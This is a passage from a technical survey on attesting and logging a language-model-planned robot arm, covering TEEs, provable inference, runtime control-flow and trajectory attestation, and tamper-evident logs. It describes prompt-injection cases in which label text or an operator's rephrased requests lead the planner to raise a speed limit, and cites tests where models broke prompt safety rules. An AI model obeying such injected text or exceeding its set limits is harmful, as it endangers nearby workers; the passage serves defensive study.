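A TPM in the packing arm's computer can help show which program sent a request to a cloud model, but it cannot measure the model that answered. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) points out that a reseller might substitute a cheaper model or an attacker might alter the answer on its way back. The answer's quality does not reliably show whether either has happened. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found no generally applicable software method for detecting substitution by a determined provider. It found TEEs to be the most robust option, but only if the provider adopts them and publishes the expected measurements.

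More providers now offer models inside trusted execution environments (TEEs). Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, reports that NEAR AI, Phala and Venice do so and that OpenAI said in November it was testing the idea. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, reports that the Canadian company Cohere sells a similar service and plans to publish its serving software so that auditors can inspect it. Most of these services advertise privacy, but a robot's owner can use the same attestation evidence to check what software handled a request.

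Intruders recently got into a Phala server running in a developer mode that bypassed the TEE's protection. In another break-in, at NEAR AI, the TEE worked but the attested software had a flaw. The company had never set an administrator password for part of SGLang, the open-source program that serves its models, and a second bug let outside requests reach that part. Between 6 and 8 November, an attacker used both to run malicious code. Volunteer reviewers had noticed the missing password in August. If the NEAR AI server had been planning for the packing arm, its attestation would have correctly identified the approved software even though an intruder could change the arm's plans.

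Other methods require less special hardware. *AEX* (2026) has the service sign a statement that links each request to its response, which exposes changes made in transit. The paper states that this does not prove which weights the service used, that there were no hidden prompts, or that the answer is true. Anthropic is working on a stronger method, in which the provider first commits to a model and then attaches a cryptographic proof that this model produced the response. An owner could check the proof without trusting the provider's computers.

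Even a perfect proof of this kind would only identify the model. The provider chooses the model it commits to, and the robot's owner cannot inspect the weights, so the owner learns that today's planner is the same as last week's but not whether it is any good. The proof is still useful because a plant that has tested its arm with one model could refuse commands when the provider switches to another, and test again. Without it, the plant might not notice the switch until the arm behaved differently.

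### Does a fixed prompt protect the limit?

Attestation can show that nobody has altered a prompt containing the 250 mm/s limit. In *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?*, Bajrami, Elshamouty and Kraus (2026), of the German institute Fraunhofer IPA, in effect tested whether an unaltered prompt is enough to keep such a limit safe. They gave four models the same safety rules for a humanoid robot. One rule capped speed at 30% of maximum when a person was within a metre, and another required the robot to stop when a person was within half a metre. The prompt stated that these rules overrode any command from the operator, and its text stayed the same throughout.

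Each session consisted of 100 commands with simulated sensor readings, and some tried to override the rules. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash rarely or never broke the rules, but GPT-4o-mini broke them up to 13 times in a session, even though a hash of the prompt would have been the same for all three models.

The team also tried giving the model only the latest 20 messages and a summary of the earlier conversation. This reduced the average number of behavioural problems by 42% to 57% for each of the three cloud models, but GPT-4o-mini's violations rose from 3.8 to 7.2 per session. The model and the safety rules were unchanged. The difference came from the conversation history, which the model reads along with any attested prompt.

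These models are small and the results come from text-only tests, although an early round in simulation gave the same ranking. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) is broader, with 32 model configurations and over 2,300 conflicts between instructions of different rank. Its closest match to a speed limit is a system prompt that restricts the values a model may pass to a tool. When a user's request conflicted with the restriction, the models followed the restriction 91.5% of the time on average. GPT 5.4 followed it every time.

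That last result is the best argument for relying on the prompt, and newer models may do as well or better. But the benchmark uses prepared conflicts with a single user message, whereas a person at the packing bench can rephrase and try again. A rule that holds in 99% of attempts has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 100 independent attempts. Repeated requests do not make a safety controller more likely to fail.

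Attesting the prompt is still useful because its wording affects how well the model resists manipulation. McCauley and colleagues compared plain rules with stricter versions that told the model to ignore attempts to override them. With the stricter versions, average compliance with the rules in the face of direct requests rose from 78.3% to 93.2%. Someone who swapped the strict version for the plain one would make the robot easier to manipulate, and a hash of the prompt would reveal the swap. However, stricter wording does not always help. Against instructions hidden in a tool's output, Qwen 3 235B resisted 5.4% of the time without a warning in its prompt and 5.5% with a detailed one.

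Bajrami and colleagues conclude that deterministic monitors should enforce hard limits such as maximum speed. They would leave the model to judge matters that are difficult to quantify, such as whether the operator seems distracted.

### The verdict on case 2

Every technique described here would approve the robot in case 2, where an adversary's instructions cause the planner to ignore the speed limit in its prompt. The weights and prompt match, and the guardrail ran but missed the problem. A signed record of the input and output could help an investigator later determine which words preceded the full-speed command.

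*KNOX* (2026) comes closest to an exception. Its planner derives a policy for the task from the user's request, and the TEE signs the policy together with hashes of the inputs it came from, so nobody can later substitute a looser one. This could help against a printed label in the camera's view, because the label is not part of the request, but not against an adversary who makes the request. The protection comes from enforcing the policy outside the model, and the attestation only shows which policy was in force.

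Therefore, if a speed limit exists only in the prompt, attestation does not protect it from someone who can talk to the arm. The installer has to put the limit where it will be enforced regardless of what anyone tells the planner.

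## Attesting what the robot does

If an intruder changes the packing arm's speed limit in the memory of a running program, the arm moves too fast even though every file on the robot still matches its approved hash. Evidence about the arm's behaviour could reveal this. A robot has integrity of behaviour when it does what its approved program and settings should make it do. This differs from the integrity of stored code and settings, which static measurement checks. An altered file, for example, may not affect the robot's behaviour for months.

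Researchers have tried to attest the path a program takes through its instructions, the commands a controller sends, and the movement of the arm. All of these methods need a description of correct behaviour to compare the evidence with, which is hard to supply when a language model writes a new plan for every request.

### The path through a program

*OAT* (Sun, Feng and colleagues, 2018) describes an attestation system for small embedded computers, using a robot arm as its main example. The arm's program receives a command from a remote controller, reads a sensor and calls the function that moves the arm. A flaw in the code that reads the sensor lets an attacker who has tampered with the sensor overwrite the command in memory. The attacker might make the program call a different function, or change only the position the arm moves to. In both cases, the program's code and its hash stay the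 same. The arm can then report success, and the controller may send other arms to do the next step.

Sun and colleagues define a property called operation execution integrity, which applies to one task at a time, such as a single arm movement. The program must follow a path that its control-flow graph allows. This graph is a map of all the jumps the code can legitimately make. In addition, every critical variable must keep its value from the moment the program sets it until the program uses it:

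V_before(x, u) = V_after(x, d)

Here x is the variable, u is an instruction that uses it, and d is the last instruction before u that legitimately set it.

Suppose the packing arm's program sets its speed variable to 250. A special compiler has added code that sends a copy of this value to the processor's TEE. An intruder then exploits a flaw elsewhere in the program to overwrite the variable with 900. When the program next uses the variable, the added code compares 900 with the protected copy, and the TEE records a violation. Linux's file measurements would miss this change. Developers mark the variables to protect, and the compiler also protects any others that influence them.

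Checking the path is harder because a program can have so many possible paths. An earlier system, C-FLAT, reduced each path to a single hash, so the verifier needed a list of all the legitimate hashes. A program with 20 two-way branches in a row has more than a million paths, and loops add more. OAT instead records one bit for each branch, plus the destination of any jump the program computes while running. The verifier uses this record to retrace the path on its own copy of the graph. Function returns are too frequent to record individually, so the TEE combines them in a running hash, much as a TPM extends a register. This reduced the size of the record by 97%.

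The team tested OAT on five small programs, including controllers for a syringe pump and a rover. The attested tasks took 2.7% longer on average, and checking the evidence took another 1.89 seconds. The team planted flaws in the programs and exploited them to redirect execution, corrupt a critical variable and trigger an unintended task. OAT detected every attack, although Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the tests were simple and that they created them themselves.

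OAT would suit the small processors inside an arm better than the Linux computer that runs the planner's software. OAT needs the program's source code, its prototype handles only single-threaded programs, and it relies on other protections to stop attackers from altering the code.

It also does little against tampering by instruction. In case 1, the arm's program loads 900 from the edited policy file with the same instruction that normally loads 250. The TEE copies 900 as the legitimate value, so every later comparison succeeds.

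### Interrupts and deadlines

Robots rely on interrupts, signals that make a processor pause its current program and immediately run other code. A packing arm's processor might use one to read a joint sensor at exact intervals. According to *ISC-FLAT* (Joia Neto and De Oliveira Nunes, 2023), existing methods for attesting a program's path were insecure unless the device disabled interrupts during the attested task. Disabling them could stop a robot from reading its sensors in the middle of a movement, which would be far more dangerous than running without attestation.

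The conflict arises because these methods record only the beginning and end of each block of instructions and assume that everything in between runs in order. If an attacker controls the code that handles an interrupt, the program may resume at the wrong place and skip some instructions, yet leave a normal record. Joia Neto and De Oliveira Nunes built a working attack of this kind. Sun and colleagues had proposed also recording the interrupt code's path, but this does not show whether the program resumed correctly afterwards.

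ISC-FLAT uses the TEE to supervise every interrupt:

1. Before the task starts, the TEE hashes the program, makes its code read-only and takes over the handling of interrupts.
2. When an interrupt arrives, the TEE saves the program's state and locks the memory that records where it should resume.
3. The ordinary interrupt code runs, but it cannot change the locked memory or add entries to the record of the path.
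4. The TEE restores the saved state and resumes the program at the right instruction.
5. At the end of the task, the TEE signs the record together with the hash of the program and the verifier's nonce.

An attacker could still prevent a report by never returning from the interrupt, but could not falsify one this way. Joia Neto and De Oliveira Nunes ran the system on an ordinary ARM microcontroller and found that it added very little running time compared with a method without interrupt support.

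Deadlines also matter for the verdict. An arm moving at 1,000 mm/s travels almost two metres in the 1.89 seconds OAT's verifier needed on average, and the verifier starts only after the task ends. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *ARI*, extended attestation to whole missions and included timing, so the evidence shows whether the robot did each part on schedule. *Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action* (2026) considers whether a verdict about a device is still valid when a decision depends on it, and calculates the time available from the physical situation. At the packing bench, that time would shrink as a person walked towards the arm.

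Doing part of the checking on the robot can give faster answers. In *ARTO* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), the device partially checks the program's path while it runs, and a remote verifier does the complete check. In tests on autopilots for robotic vehicles, the added running time stayed within real-time limits. This seems the better arrangement for a robot arm, since a local check could stop a movement that a remote verifier would only report.

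### Predicting a controller's commands

Many industrial machines have neither a TEE nor a TPM, and their manufacturers may not let anyone modify the firmware. An independent device can still monitor a controller's inputs and outputs. Chen, Poskitt and Sun (2021), in *Code Integrity Attestation for PLCs using Black Box Neural Network Predictions*, call this behavioural attestation. They describe an earlier proposal in which the verifier sends false control signals and compares the machine's physical response with a mathematical model. Their own method predicts the controller's commands instead of modelling the physical process.

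They tested it on a small but working water-treatment plant with six programmable logic controllers (PLCs), the industrial computers that run machines and processes. They translated each PLC's program into Python and ran the copies on random inputs to see which commands they would send to the pumps and valves. They then trained a neural network for each PLC on 90,000 of these examples. In use, each network receives the same inputs as the real PLC, and a mismatch between its prediction and the PLC's command raises an alarm.

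The team compared the predictions with about four hours of data from the real plant, which was not under attack. For five of the six PLCs, at most 0.4% of predictions were wrong. For the other, 24% were wrong because the network mispredicted one recurring combination of inputs. Retraining with 100 correct examples of that combination reduced the error rate to 0.01%. A plant would need a similar trial period. Even an error rate of 0.01% may be too high for a device that checks often, since one prediction a second would produce eight or nine false alarms a day.

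To test detection, the team made 120 random changes to the Python copies, keeping only changes that affected the commands. They tried each altered program on 1,000 sets of inputs for which it gave a different command from the original. The networks detected the difference every time. This is a good result, but the test used copies of the programs, and a clever saboteur might choose different changes.

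Chen and colleagues also considered an insider who knows every detail of the neural network and adds small errors to the sensor readings to mislead it. With errors of up to 1%, the insider changed a predicted command in 9.4% of attempts. But hiding a particular act of sabotage requires a particular wrong prediction, which the insider achieved in only 0.18% of attempts. With errors of up to 10%, these figures rose to 61% and 1.6%.

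The main limitation is that this method cannot detect tampering until it affects a command. If someone alters a PLC's program so that it misbehaves next month, the method gives no warning until then. If the PLC can produce a hash of its program, the hash would reveal the change immediately.

The method also relies on PLCs being deterministic, so that the same inputs always produce the same commands. At the packing bench, the method would work for the small program that slows the arm when the planner reports a person. If somebody trained a network on that program while its limit was 250 mm/s, a command for 900 mm/s would stand out. The method would not work in the same way for the planner, which may answer the same request with different plans.

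### Comparing movement with the intended path

A controller can send the right commands while the arm moves wrongly, for example because someone has altered the software between the controller and the motors. *TAT*, a system presented at USENIX Security by Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), therefore attests the arm's movement. They define trajectory integrity as the conformity of a robot arm's motion to its intended path. They argue that earlier work on a program's execution path and data leaves out what the motion means, so it cannot adequately verify what an arm physically does.

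TAT describes the intended motion with a Timed Motion Event Graph and checks it against measurements of events and of the joints. For the packing arm, the events might include starting a movement or closing the gripper, and the joint measurements would show where the arm went. Both are useful because the arm could produce the right events in the right order and still reach too far or move too fast.

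Yao and colleagues consider adversaries who alter the production logic, the arm's positioning or its dynamics. A raised speed limit would presumably count as a change in dynamics. They built a hardware and software prototype on an open-source arm, ran real-world task programs and modified parameters that affect motion. They report that TAT effectively attested the trajectory under these modifications. It used at most 2.30% more memory and 0.14% more time, so a ten-second packing movement would take at most 14 milliseconds longer.

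The delay is so short that an operator would never notice it, which is encouraging. The results also concern the kind of machine at the packing bench, whereas OAT's test programs only resemble parts of one. But the tests changed the parameters of known tasks, and those changes are easier for a verifier to check than a task that is new to it.

Sound can also provide evidence of movement. In *WaveVerif* (2025), a smartphone or microphone near the robot records its noise, and a trained model compares the recording with the sounds of legitimate movements. The tests included simple movements along three axes and longer workflows such as packaging. An intruder on the robot's computer cannot rewrite a recording made on a separate phone, an advantage over evidence from the robot's own sensors. However, someone must first record each legitimate movement.

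### Watching the motors from inside a TEE

*Janus*, by Longari, Jannone and colleagues, takes a different approach, which does not need reconfiguring when the robot gets a new task. It divides the robot's controller into two parts. The high-level controller calculates where each joint should be at every moment, and the low-level controller adjusts the motors to get it there. Janus checks whether the low-level controller follows the high-level controller's commands.

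It uses a method from robotics that engineers normally use to detect collisions. A mathematical model of the arm relates its motion to the forces acting on it:

M(q)q̈ + C(q, q̇)q̇ + g(q) = τ + τ_K

The joint positions are q, and the dots mark their speeds and accelerations. M stands for the arm's inertia, C for the effects of the moving joints on one another, and g for gravity. The motors supply the torque τ, and τ_K is any additional torque that the model attributes to an attack. Janus calculates a signal r that follows this additional torque:

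ṙ = K(τ_K − r)

The constant K sets how quickly r responds. If K is 10 per second and an attack suddenly adds 20 newton-metres, r rises from zero to about 12.6 in a tenth of a second and then approaches 20. Janus raises an alarm when the size of r reaches a threshold. Friction and small errors in the model also affect r, so a low threshold causes false alarms, but a high one misses subtle attacks.

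The detector runs in a TEE on the same processor as the low-level controller. A timer regularly interrupts the control software so that the TEE can read the important sensors directly and stop the motors if r is too large. An intruder who takes over the control software therefore cannot switch off the detector or alter its sensor data. On a development board, each check took 1.408 milliseconds, nearly all of it spent on the calculation. That would fit between the commands of many robots. On a slower processor, Janus could run the check once every few commands instead.

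Longari and colleagues simulated attacks on an arm with two joints. Janus detected a sudden fixed error in the position signal within 0.07 seconds, before the arm strayed more than 2.3 mm. Attacks that grew slowly were much harder to detect. In the straight-line test, which represents pick-and-place work, Janus missed both attacks that made the position signal drift, and one of them moved the arm 281 mm from its path.

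Longari and colleagues argue that slow attacks pose a limited threat of physical damage and are more likely to spoil products. That is probably right for a robot in a cage. But at a packing bench, 281 mm is enough for the gripper to reach the operator's hands, so the arm would still need its safety controller to limit its position and speed.

The simulation produced no false alarms, but the team had chosen the thresholds to avoid them on the same four movements. They also measured the motors of a real six-jointed arm, where ordinary disturbances produced values about a thousand times smaller than the thresholds. This suggests false alarms would be rare in normal use.

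For tampering by instruction, the most important assumption is that the high-level controller always supplies correct values for the intended task. Longari and colleagues exclude malicious changes to the task and suggest protecting that controller by other means, such as trusted computing. At the packing bench, the planner's requests reach the motors through this trusted controller. If somebody talks the planner into a harmful movement, the low-level controller carries it out accurately and r stays near zero.

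### When the plan is new every time

These methods all compare a system's behaviour with what is expected of it. OAT uses the graph of an approved program, the water plant method uses a copy of each controller's program, and TAT uses the intended path. Somebody can prepare these in advance when a machine repeats the same work. Janus can work without knowing the task in advance only because it accepts whatever task the high-level controller sets.

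A controller's actions can still be checked when its tasks come from a fixed list but arrive in an unpredictable order. *Towards Provable Security in Industrial Control Systems Via Dynamic Protocol Attestation* (2024) gives the example of a store with nine bays for coloured items. If the operator asks to store a red item, the controller should check that there is room and then store it, and if the operator asks for a blue item, the controller should check that the store contains one and then retrieve it. A checker can use the contents of the bays and the operator's requests to test whether the controller's actions follow the specification.

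This works because each request has one defined meaning. But an operator who tells the packing arm to "clear some space for the big order" leaves the planner to decide what that means. The planner might stack the trays on the left today and on the right tomorrow, and both could be fine. A verifier that accepts only one exact path would raise a false alarm on one of those days. The plant could widen the tolerance to cover every reasonable way of clearing the bench, but the verifier would then also accept many harmful movements.

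The severity of the problem depends on what the planner is allowed to produce. Zhang and colleagues' mobile robot accepted only Move, Turn and Stop. A developer could use a method like OAT to attest the code behind those three commands, because that code does not change between requests. The evidence would show that the robot moved 700 mm when the planner requested it, but not whether the move was a good idea.

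A planner that writes Python makes this harder, since each script has its own control-flow graph. If software automatically built a new graph from each script, or worked out the intended path from each plan, the planner would supply both the behaviour and the standard for judging it. A harmful plan carried out faithfully would then pass. The same problem arises when a script registers the hash of a policy file that the planner has just edited.

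The description of correct behaviour therefore has to come from a source that the adversary's instructions cannot influence, such as a mission that an authorized person has signed. A less specific description is easier to provide. A safety engineer cannot list every path the arm may take, but can specify that it must never exceed 250 mm/s near a person. Checking the arm's movement against that rule would still work when every plan is new, although it would establish much less than trajectory integrity does.

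The experiments on these methods used small embedded programs, water-plant controllers, preset movements and ordinary robot tasks. They did not measure how many false alarms a language-model planner would cause or how many harmful plans would pass as legitimate. Until someone measures both on a robot whose plans vary, TAT's low overhead is weak evidence of how useful it would be at the packing bench.

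### Cases 1 and 3

In case 1, OAT and Janus would both accept the new limit of 900 mm/s, because approved code loads it and the motors follow it correctly. A check on the arm's movement would also accept it if the check took the expected speed from the altered file. If the safety engineer had stored the 250 mm/s limit separately, the check could raise an alarm the first time the arm moved too fast near someone. Even if the alarm took only a tenth of a second, the arm would already have travelled 90 mm.

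The check also needs input on whether a person is near. In case 1 it could use the planner's own report, since the planner still recognises people and only the limit has changed. Relying on that report would be unwise in general, because an adversary who can get the planner to raise a limit may also be able to get it to stop reporting people. A separate sensor would solve this and would also expose the full-speed command in case 2. But a plant that buys such a sensor should first connect it to the safety controller, which can slow the arm instead of reporting afterwards that it was too fast.

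Case 3 is harder for these methods to detect because the harm may not show in the arm's movement. If the drain cleaner is where the juice normally stands, the arm follows the intended path at 240 mm/s and packs the wrong bottle. If the cleaner is on another shelf, a verifier with a record that the arm should be packing juice could detect the detour, but it would raise the same alarm when the operator had a good reason to send the arm there. The plant could avoid those false alarms by limiting the arm to movements approved in advance, but then there would be little point in giving it a language model.

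## Tamper-evident logs

If the packing arm does something harmful that no check catches, the plant has to work out what happened, and the robot's log is the natural place to start. An intruder who controls the robot's computer can edit an ordinary log like any other file. A tamper-evident log lets a reader detect such an edit, though it doesn't prevent it.

### A chain of three changes

The simplest tamper-evident log is a hash chain, in which each record contains the hash of the previous one. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a logging system for AI agents, traces the idea to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping. *Traceable World State* (2026) applies it to robots and calculates the hash of record *i* as:

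h_i = SHA256(C(v_i, i, h_{i−1}, u_i))

Here u_i is the new entry, i is its position in the log, v_i is the version of the record format, and h_{i−1} is the previous record's hash. C converts these values to a standard form, because a stray space would otherwise change the hash.

Suppose the packing arm's log contains three changes to its speed limit near people. The hashes are again made up.

| Record | Time | Change | Previous hash | Own hash |
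|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:10 | 250 to 200 mm/s, by the safety engineer | 0000 | 4d1a |
| 2 | 14:32 | 200 to 900 mm/s, by the planner's tool | 4d1a | b7e3 |
| 3 | 16:05 | 900 to 200 mm/s, by the safety engineer | b7e3 | 2c90 |

An intruder later changes the new limit in record 2 from 900 to 240. The edited record hashes to 5f08, which does not match the stored b7e3. If the intruder replaces the stored hash too, record 3 still contains b7e3 as the hash of record 2. The reading program in *Traceable World State* stops at the first invalid record and reports its line number, so plant staff would know where to look.

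A more thorough intruder also rewrites record 3, changing its old value to 240 and its previous hash to 5f08. Record 3's own hash then becomes e61d. Every link now matches, and only someone who kept a copy of 2c90 can tell that the history has changed.

### Trees and signed checkpoints

Checking a hash chain means going through all the records, which is slow for a long log. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009), Crosby and Wallach described a log structure based on a Merkle tree and compared it with a hash chain on a log of 80 million events. Proving that one event was in the log could take 800 MB of data with the hash chain but only 3 KB with their structure.

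A Merkle tree hashes each record separately, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, and so on until one hash remains. This last hash is the root. For four records with hashes h₁ to h₄:

root = H(H(h₁ || h₂) || H(h₃ || h₄))

To prove that record 2 is in the log, the log's keeper supplies the record, h₁ and the hash of the other pair. The reader recalculates the root from these and compares the result with the known root. Doubling the size of the log adds only one hash to the proof.

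Crosby and Wallach also use the tree to prove that an older and a newer root match on the records they both cover. If somebody rolls the log back to noon and continues it with different entries, no valid proof will connect the original 3 p.m. root to the new root.

To make a signed checkpoint, the log's keeper signs the current root, usually along with the number of records. Two signed checkpoints with different roots for the same number of records are evidence of misconduct that anyone with the keeper's public key can check.

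*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) measured what each layer detects. The researchers logged 10,000 simulated actions by AI agents and tampered with the log at ten positions.

| Tampering | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle tree | Both, with roots published elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing a record | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting a record | 90% | 100% | 100% |
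| Changing the order | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Presenting a different history | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain alone missed changes to the final record, because no later record contained its hash. The test covered only ten positions, but the outcome follows from how the structures work, so a larger test would probably give similar results.

None of these layers detects an action that never reached the log. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals.

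### Why an outsider needs a copy

The party that keeps a log may have a reason to change it. Suppose the arm injures someone, and the plant holds both the log and the signing key. The plant could give the accident investigator a history in which the limit never rose above 250 mm/s, and give its insurer the original. Both versions would have matching hashes and valid signatures.

*Think Global, Act Local* (2020) explains that readers cannot detect such a split unless they learn of each other's checkpoints from someone other than the log's server. It proposes witnesses, outside parties that track the checkpoints. Witnesses also help an honest plant, because someone who steals the signing key could show a false log to chosen targets without the plant's knowledge. *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (2015) describes this attack and suggests having many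 parties sign each entry. With more than 3,000 signers, up to 1,000 could collude without being able to rewrite the history.

A packing plant hardly needs thousands of witnesses. Crosby and Wallach assume at least one incorruptible auditor and stress that the log must actually be audited, because tampering otherwise goes undetected. *Software Distribution Transparency and Auditability* (2017) stores the first log's signed roots in a second log, which works unless the two operators collude. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a defence for language-controlled robots, periodically signs the last hash or deposits it with a separate trusted service.

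Bindschaedler and colleagues publish their roots on a blockchain, a public record that no single party controls. They put the cost at $2.30 per 100,000 events when they publish a root every 100 events. At one event per second, an intruder could still rewrite up to the last 100 seconds of the log without contradicting a published root. The team considers write-once storage sufficient for internal audits and recommends the blockchain for parties that have not agreed in advance on whom to trust. For the packing arm, regularly sending checkpoints to the installer or the insurer would probably be enough.

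### AMORT-V1: attestation reports in a log

A log can also hold attestation reports, so a plant can show what software its machines reported over time. This is harder for industrial controllers because they stay in service for decades, so their signatures should withstand future quantum computers. An earlier study measured post-quantum attestation on OpenPLC, open-source software that turns an ordinary computer into a programmable logic controller. Hash-based signing took 88% to 99% of the time for each attestation. Some schemes must also save their state before releasing each signature, which limited the system to 217 such operations per second.

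In November, Das, Agendia and colleagues (2026), in *AMORT-V1*, proposed signing batches of reports instead of individual ones. Their protocol works as follows:

1. A device and a central computer set up a shared key using ML-KEM, a post-quantum standard for establishing keys. The central computer signs a record of the terms.
2. The device regularly reports the hash of its software. Each report has a sequence number and a message authentication code (MAC), which only someone with the shared key can compute.
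3. The central computer checks the MAC and adds the report to a Merkle tree.
4. After *k* reports, the central computer signs a checkpoint and saves it to disk. The checkpoint contains the root, the previous checkpoint's hash and the range of sequence numbers from each device. It also contains a separate root for each device's own reports.
5. The device releases a key that lets outsiders confirm that it wrote the reports.

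The central computer also has the shared key, so it could invent a report with a valid MAC. Each report therefore carries another code, made with a key that only the device holds. The device releases this key after the central computer has signed the checkpoint and can no longer substitute an invented report. Each of these keys is the hash of the next, and the signed terms contain the start of the chain, so an outsider can check a released key by hashing it repeatedly until the result matches the start.

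The team first tested a Python model of the protocol against 27 attacks, including altered reports, replayed reports and conflicting checkpoints. The model rejected all 27 with the expected error and accepted five legitimate uses. The team chose the attacks itself, but one of them, case A20, had exposed a real flaw in an earlier version. That version recorded only the range of sequence numbers for each device, so a dishonest central computer could drop report 3 from a device, insert a different record and still declare reports 1 to 5 with the right total. Someone who has the device's original reports can now detect this using the separate root for each device, but an auditor who has only the checkpoints cannot.

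The testbed had seven Raspberry Pi 5 computers. One was the central computer, one tested the effect on a PLC's timing, and five ran OpenPLC for tests of restarts and full software measurement. The timing test ran for 210,000 control cycles with no missed deadlines. In 150 trials, the team restored a device to an outdated state. Without protection, the devices reused 19,200 sequence numbers in total, which would make missing reports harder to detect, but with a counter in a TPM they reused none.

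The cost of each report to the central computer is:

cost(k) = C_MAC + C_leaf + (C_sign + C_write) / k

Checking the MAC and updating the tree take 2.81 microseconds per report. A signature with ML-DSA, one of the post-quantum standards, takes 255 microseconds, and a write to disk takes 4.24 milliseconds, but both happen only once per checkpoint. Das and colleagues compared a checkpoint after every report with one after every 4,096:

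| | Checkpoint every report | Checkpoint every 4,096 reports | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without saving to disk | 306.2 µs per report | 3.40 µs per report | 90-fold |
| Saving to disk | 4,354 µs per report | 4.96 µs per report | 878-fold |

Most of the 878-fold saving comes from writing to disk less often.

The drawback is that a missing report can go unnoticed until the next checkpoint. With a checkpoint every *k* reports and *r* reports arriving per second, the longest delay is *k*/*r* seconds. If one device reports every second, the delay is at most 64 seconds with a checkpoint every 64 reports and 68 minutes with one every 4,096. The team removed one report from each of 200 batches of 4,096. The next checkpoint exposed the omission every time, after a median of 2,014 reports and at most 4,079.

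The 878-fold saving from batching reports comes with a very long delay, which a plant with one arm has no reason to accept. Its central computer would need about 4 milliseconds of each second to sign and save every report individually. With 10,000 devices, the same approach would need over 43 seconds of work every second, so batching becomes essential. The test at that scale used 10,000 identities on one central computer, not 10,000 machines.

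Measuring the software can take far longer than reporting the result. Hashing a complete 355 MB OpenPLC installation took 0.39 seconds when the files were already in memory and 8.4 seconds when they were not. Checkpoints do not reduce this time. Most of the experiments used a 4 KB stand-in for the software.

Das and colleagues state that AMORT-V1 does not guarantee that the reported state is correct. They assume that nobody has compromised the program that measures the software, and they exclude changes made in memory after the measurement. If an intruder replaced the measuring program, the device could keep reporting the approved hash for years, and the log would preserve the false reports.

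### Do this year's attacks affect AMORT-V1?

Das and colleagues let the central computer sign checkpoints with either ML-DSA or SLH-DSA. ML-DSA relies on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. *Assessing the Real-World Impact of Post-Quantum Cryptography on WPA-Enterprise Networks* (2026) explains that SLH-DSA relies on hash functions. Both are NIST standards, so the undisclosed weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found do not affect them, which is also reassuring about the hash functions used in hash chains and Merkle trees.

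Anthropic separately published a new quantum attack on the kind of lattice problem behind ML-DSA and ML-KEM. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) is a review of the attack by a group of cryptographers. Even against the smallest versions of the standards, the attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, much more than older attacks need. The result matters because it implies that security would grow more slowly than expected if designers enlarged the schemes in a particular way. *Provable Subexponential Algorithms for NIST Third-Round Lattice Families* (2026) likewise concerns a family of ML-DSA-like schemes in which a parameter called the ring degree keeps growing, whereas the real standard fixes it at 256.

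So neither result breaks AMORT-V1's signatures, although CIRG expects improvements to Anthropic's attack soon. CIRG advises users to choose the highest security level they can support and to design systems that let them replace a scheme quickly. AMORT-V1 uses ML-DSA-65, the middle of ML-DSA's three security levels.

A plant operator who wants to rely less on lattice-based cryptography could sign checkpoints with SLH-DSA. Each signature takes about 32 milliseconds, but with a checkpoint every 4,096 reports, the total time is still only 12 microseconds per report. The protocol would still rely partly on lattices because it uses ML-KEM and ML-DSA when a device and the central computer agree on keys.

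### True records of false statements

An intact log can still contain false statements. If an intruder uses the safety engineer's stolen password to raise the speed limit, the log will show the engineer's name. It correctly records which account made the change, but a reader could easily conclude that the engineer made it.

According to Bindschaedler and colleagues, an adversary who takes over the computer can write whatever they like in the log from then on. Readers can still detect changes to earlier entries if a suitable copy or published root exists elsewhere. The team recommends that a record of human approval include a signature tied to the particular action, because a line of text saying that somebody approved it would prove little.

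False sensor readings cause a similar problem even if nobody alters the log. With false range data like Dorzhiev's, a Merkle tree can prove that the robot received a reading of 300 mm at 14:32, but not that anything was 300 mm away.

### What an investigator would need

In case 1, the planner raises the limit in the policy file because of text on a printed label. An investigator would need the text that reached the planner, its source, the tool call that followed, and the limit before and after. Ordinary records of AI agents may contain some of this, but the survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) found that protection against later changes was their least developed feature. According to Bindschaedler and colleagues, the EU's AI Act requires automatic logs for high-risk systems but does not require the logs to be tamper-evident.

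Bindschaedler and colleagues record eight things about each action:

- the tool call that the model proposed;
- the guardrail's verdict and the version of its rules;
- any human approval;
- the command that ran;
- its effects;
- the documents and tool outputs that the model had used;
- hashes of the agent's code;
- any other agent that had delegated the task.

For case 1, the proposed call would contain the 900 mm/s limit, and the list of tool outputs could include the label's text if a vision tool had read it. None of the eight fields is specifically for the operator's words, so the plant would have to add a transcript to record a spoken attack. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) gives a sample log entry that links each tool call to a user, a session and a plan, which would at least identify the conversation.

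A hash of the label's text can confirm that a given text matches the original, but nobody can recover the text from the hash, so the plant has to keep the originals, including camera images. Bindschaedler and colleagues store the full contents separately and warn that without them, the published root shows only that a log existed.

OPC UA, a standard for exchanging data between industrial machines, has a suitable record for the values. OPC Foundation's *6.4.25 AuditWriteUpdateEventType* requires fields for the old and new values whenever someone writes a setting. However, a server that does not have the old value may leave that field empty, and the investigator would see the new value, 900, without knowing whether the limit had gone up or down. An extension in OPC Foundation's *8.5 FdtAuditWriteUpdateEventType* adds the units. Unified Automation's *NET Based OPC UA Client/Server SDK* lists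 the user and the time among the event's other fields. In case 1, that user might be the planner's account, so the investigator would still need the record of the planner's input to find the label.

Even a complete log would not prove that the label caused the change. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave out the model's reasoning, partly because it varies between models and because providers may forbid logging it. The log would show that the label was in the input and that the tool call came next. That is strong circumstantial evidence if the label mentions speed limits, but weaker if the planner had read twenty other things.

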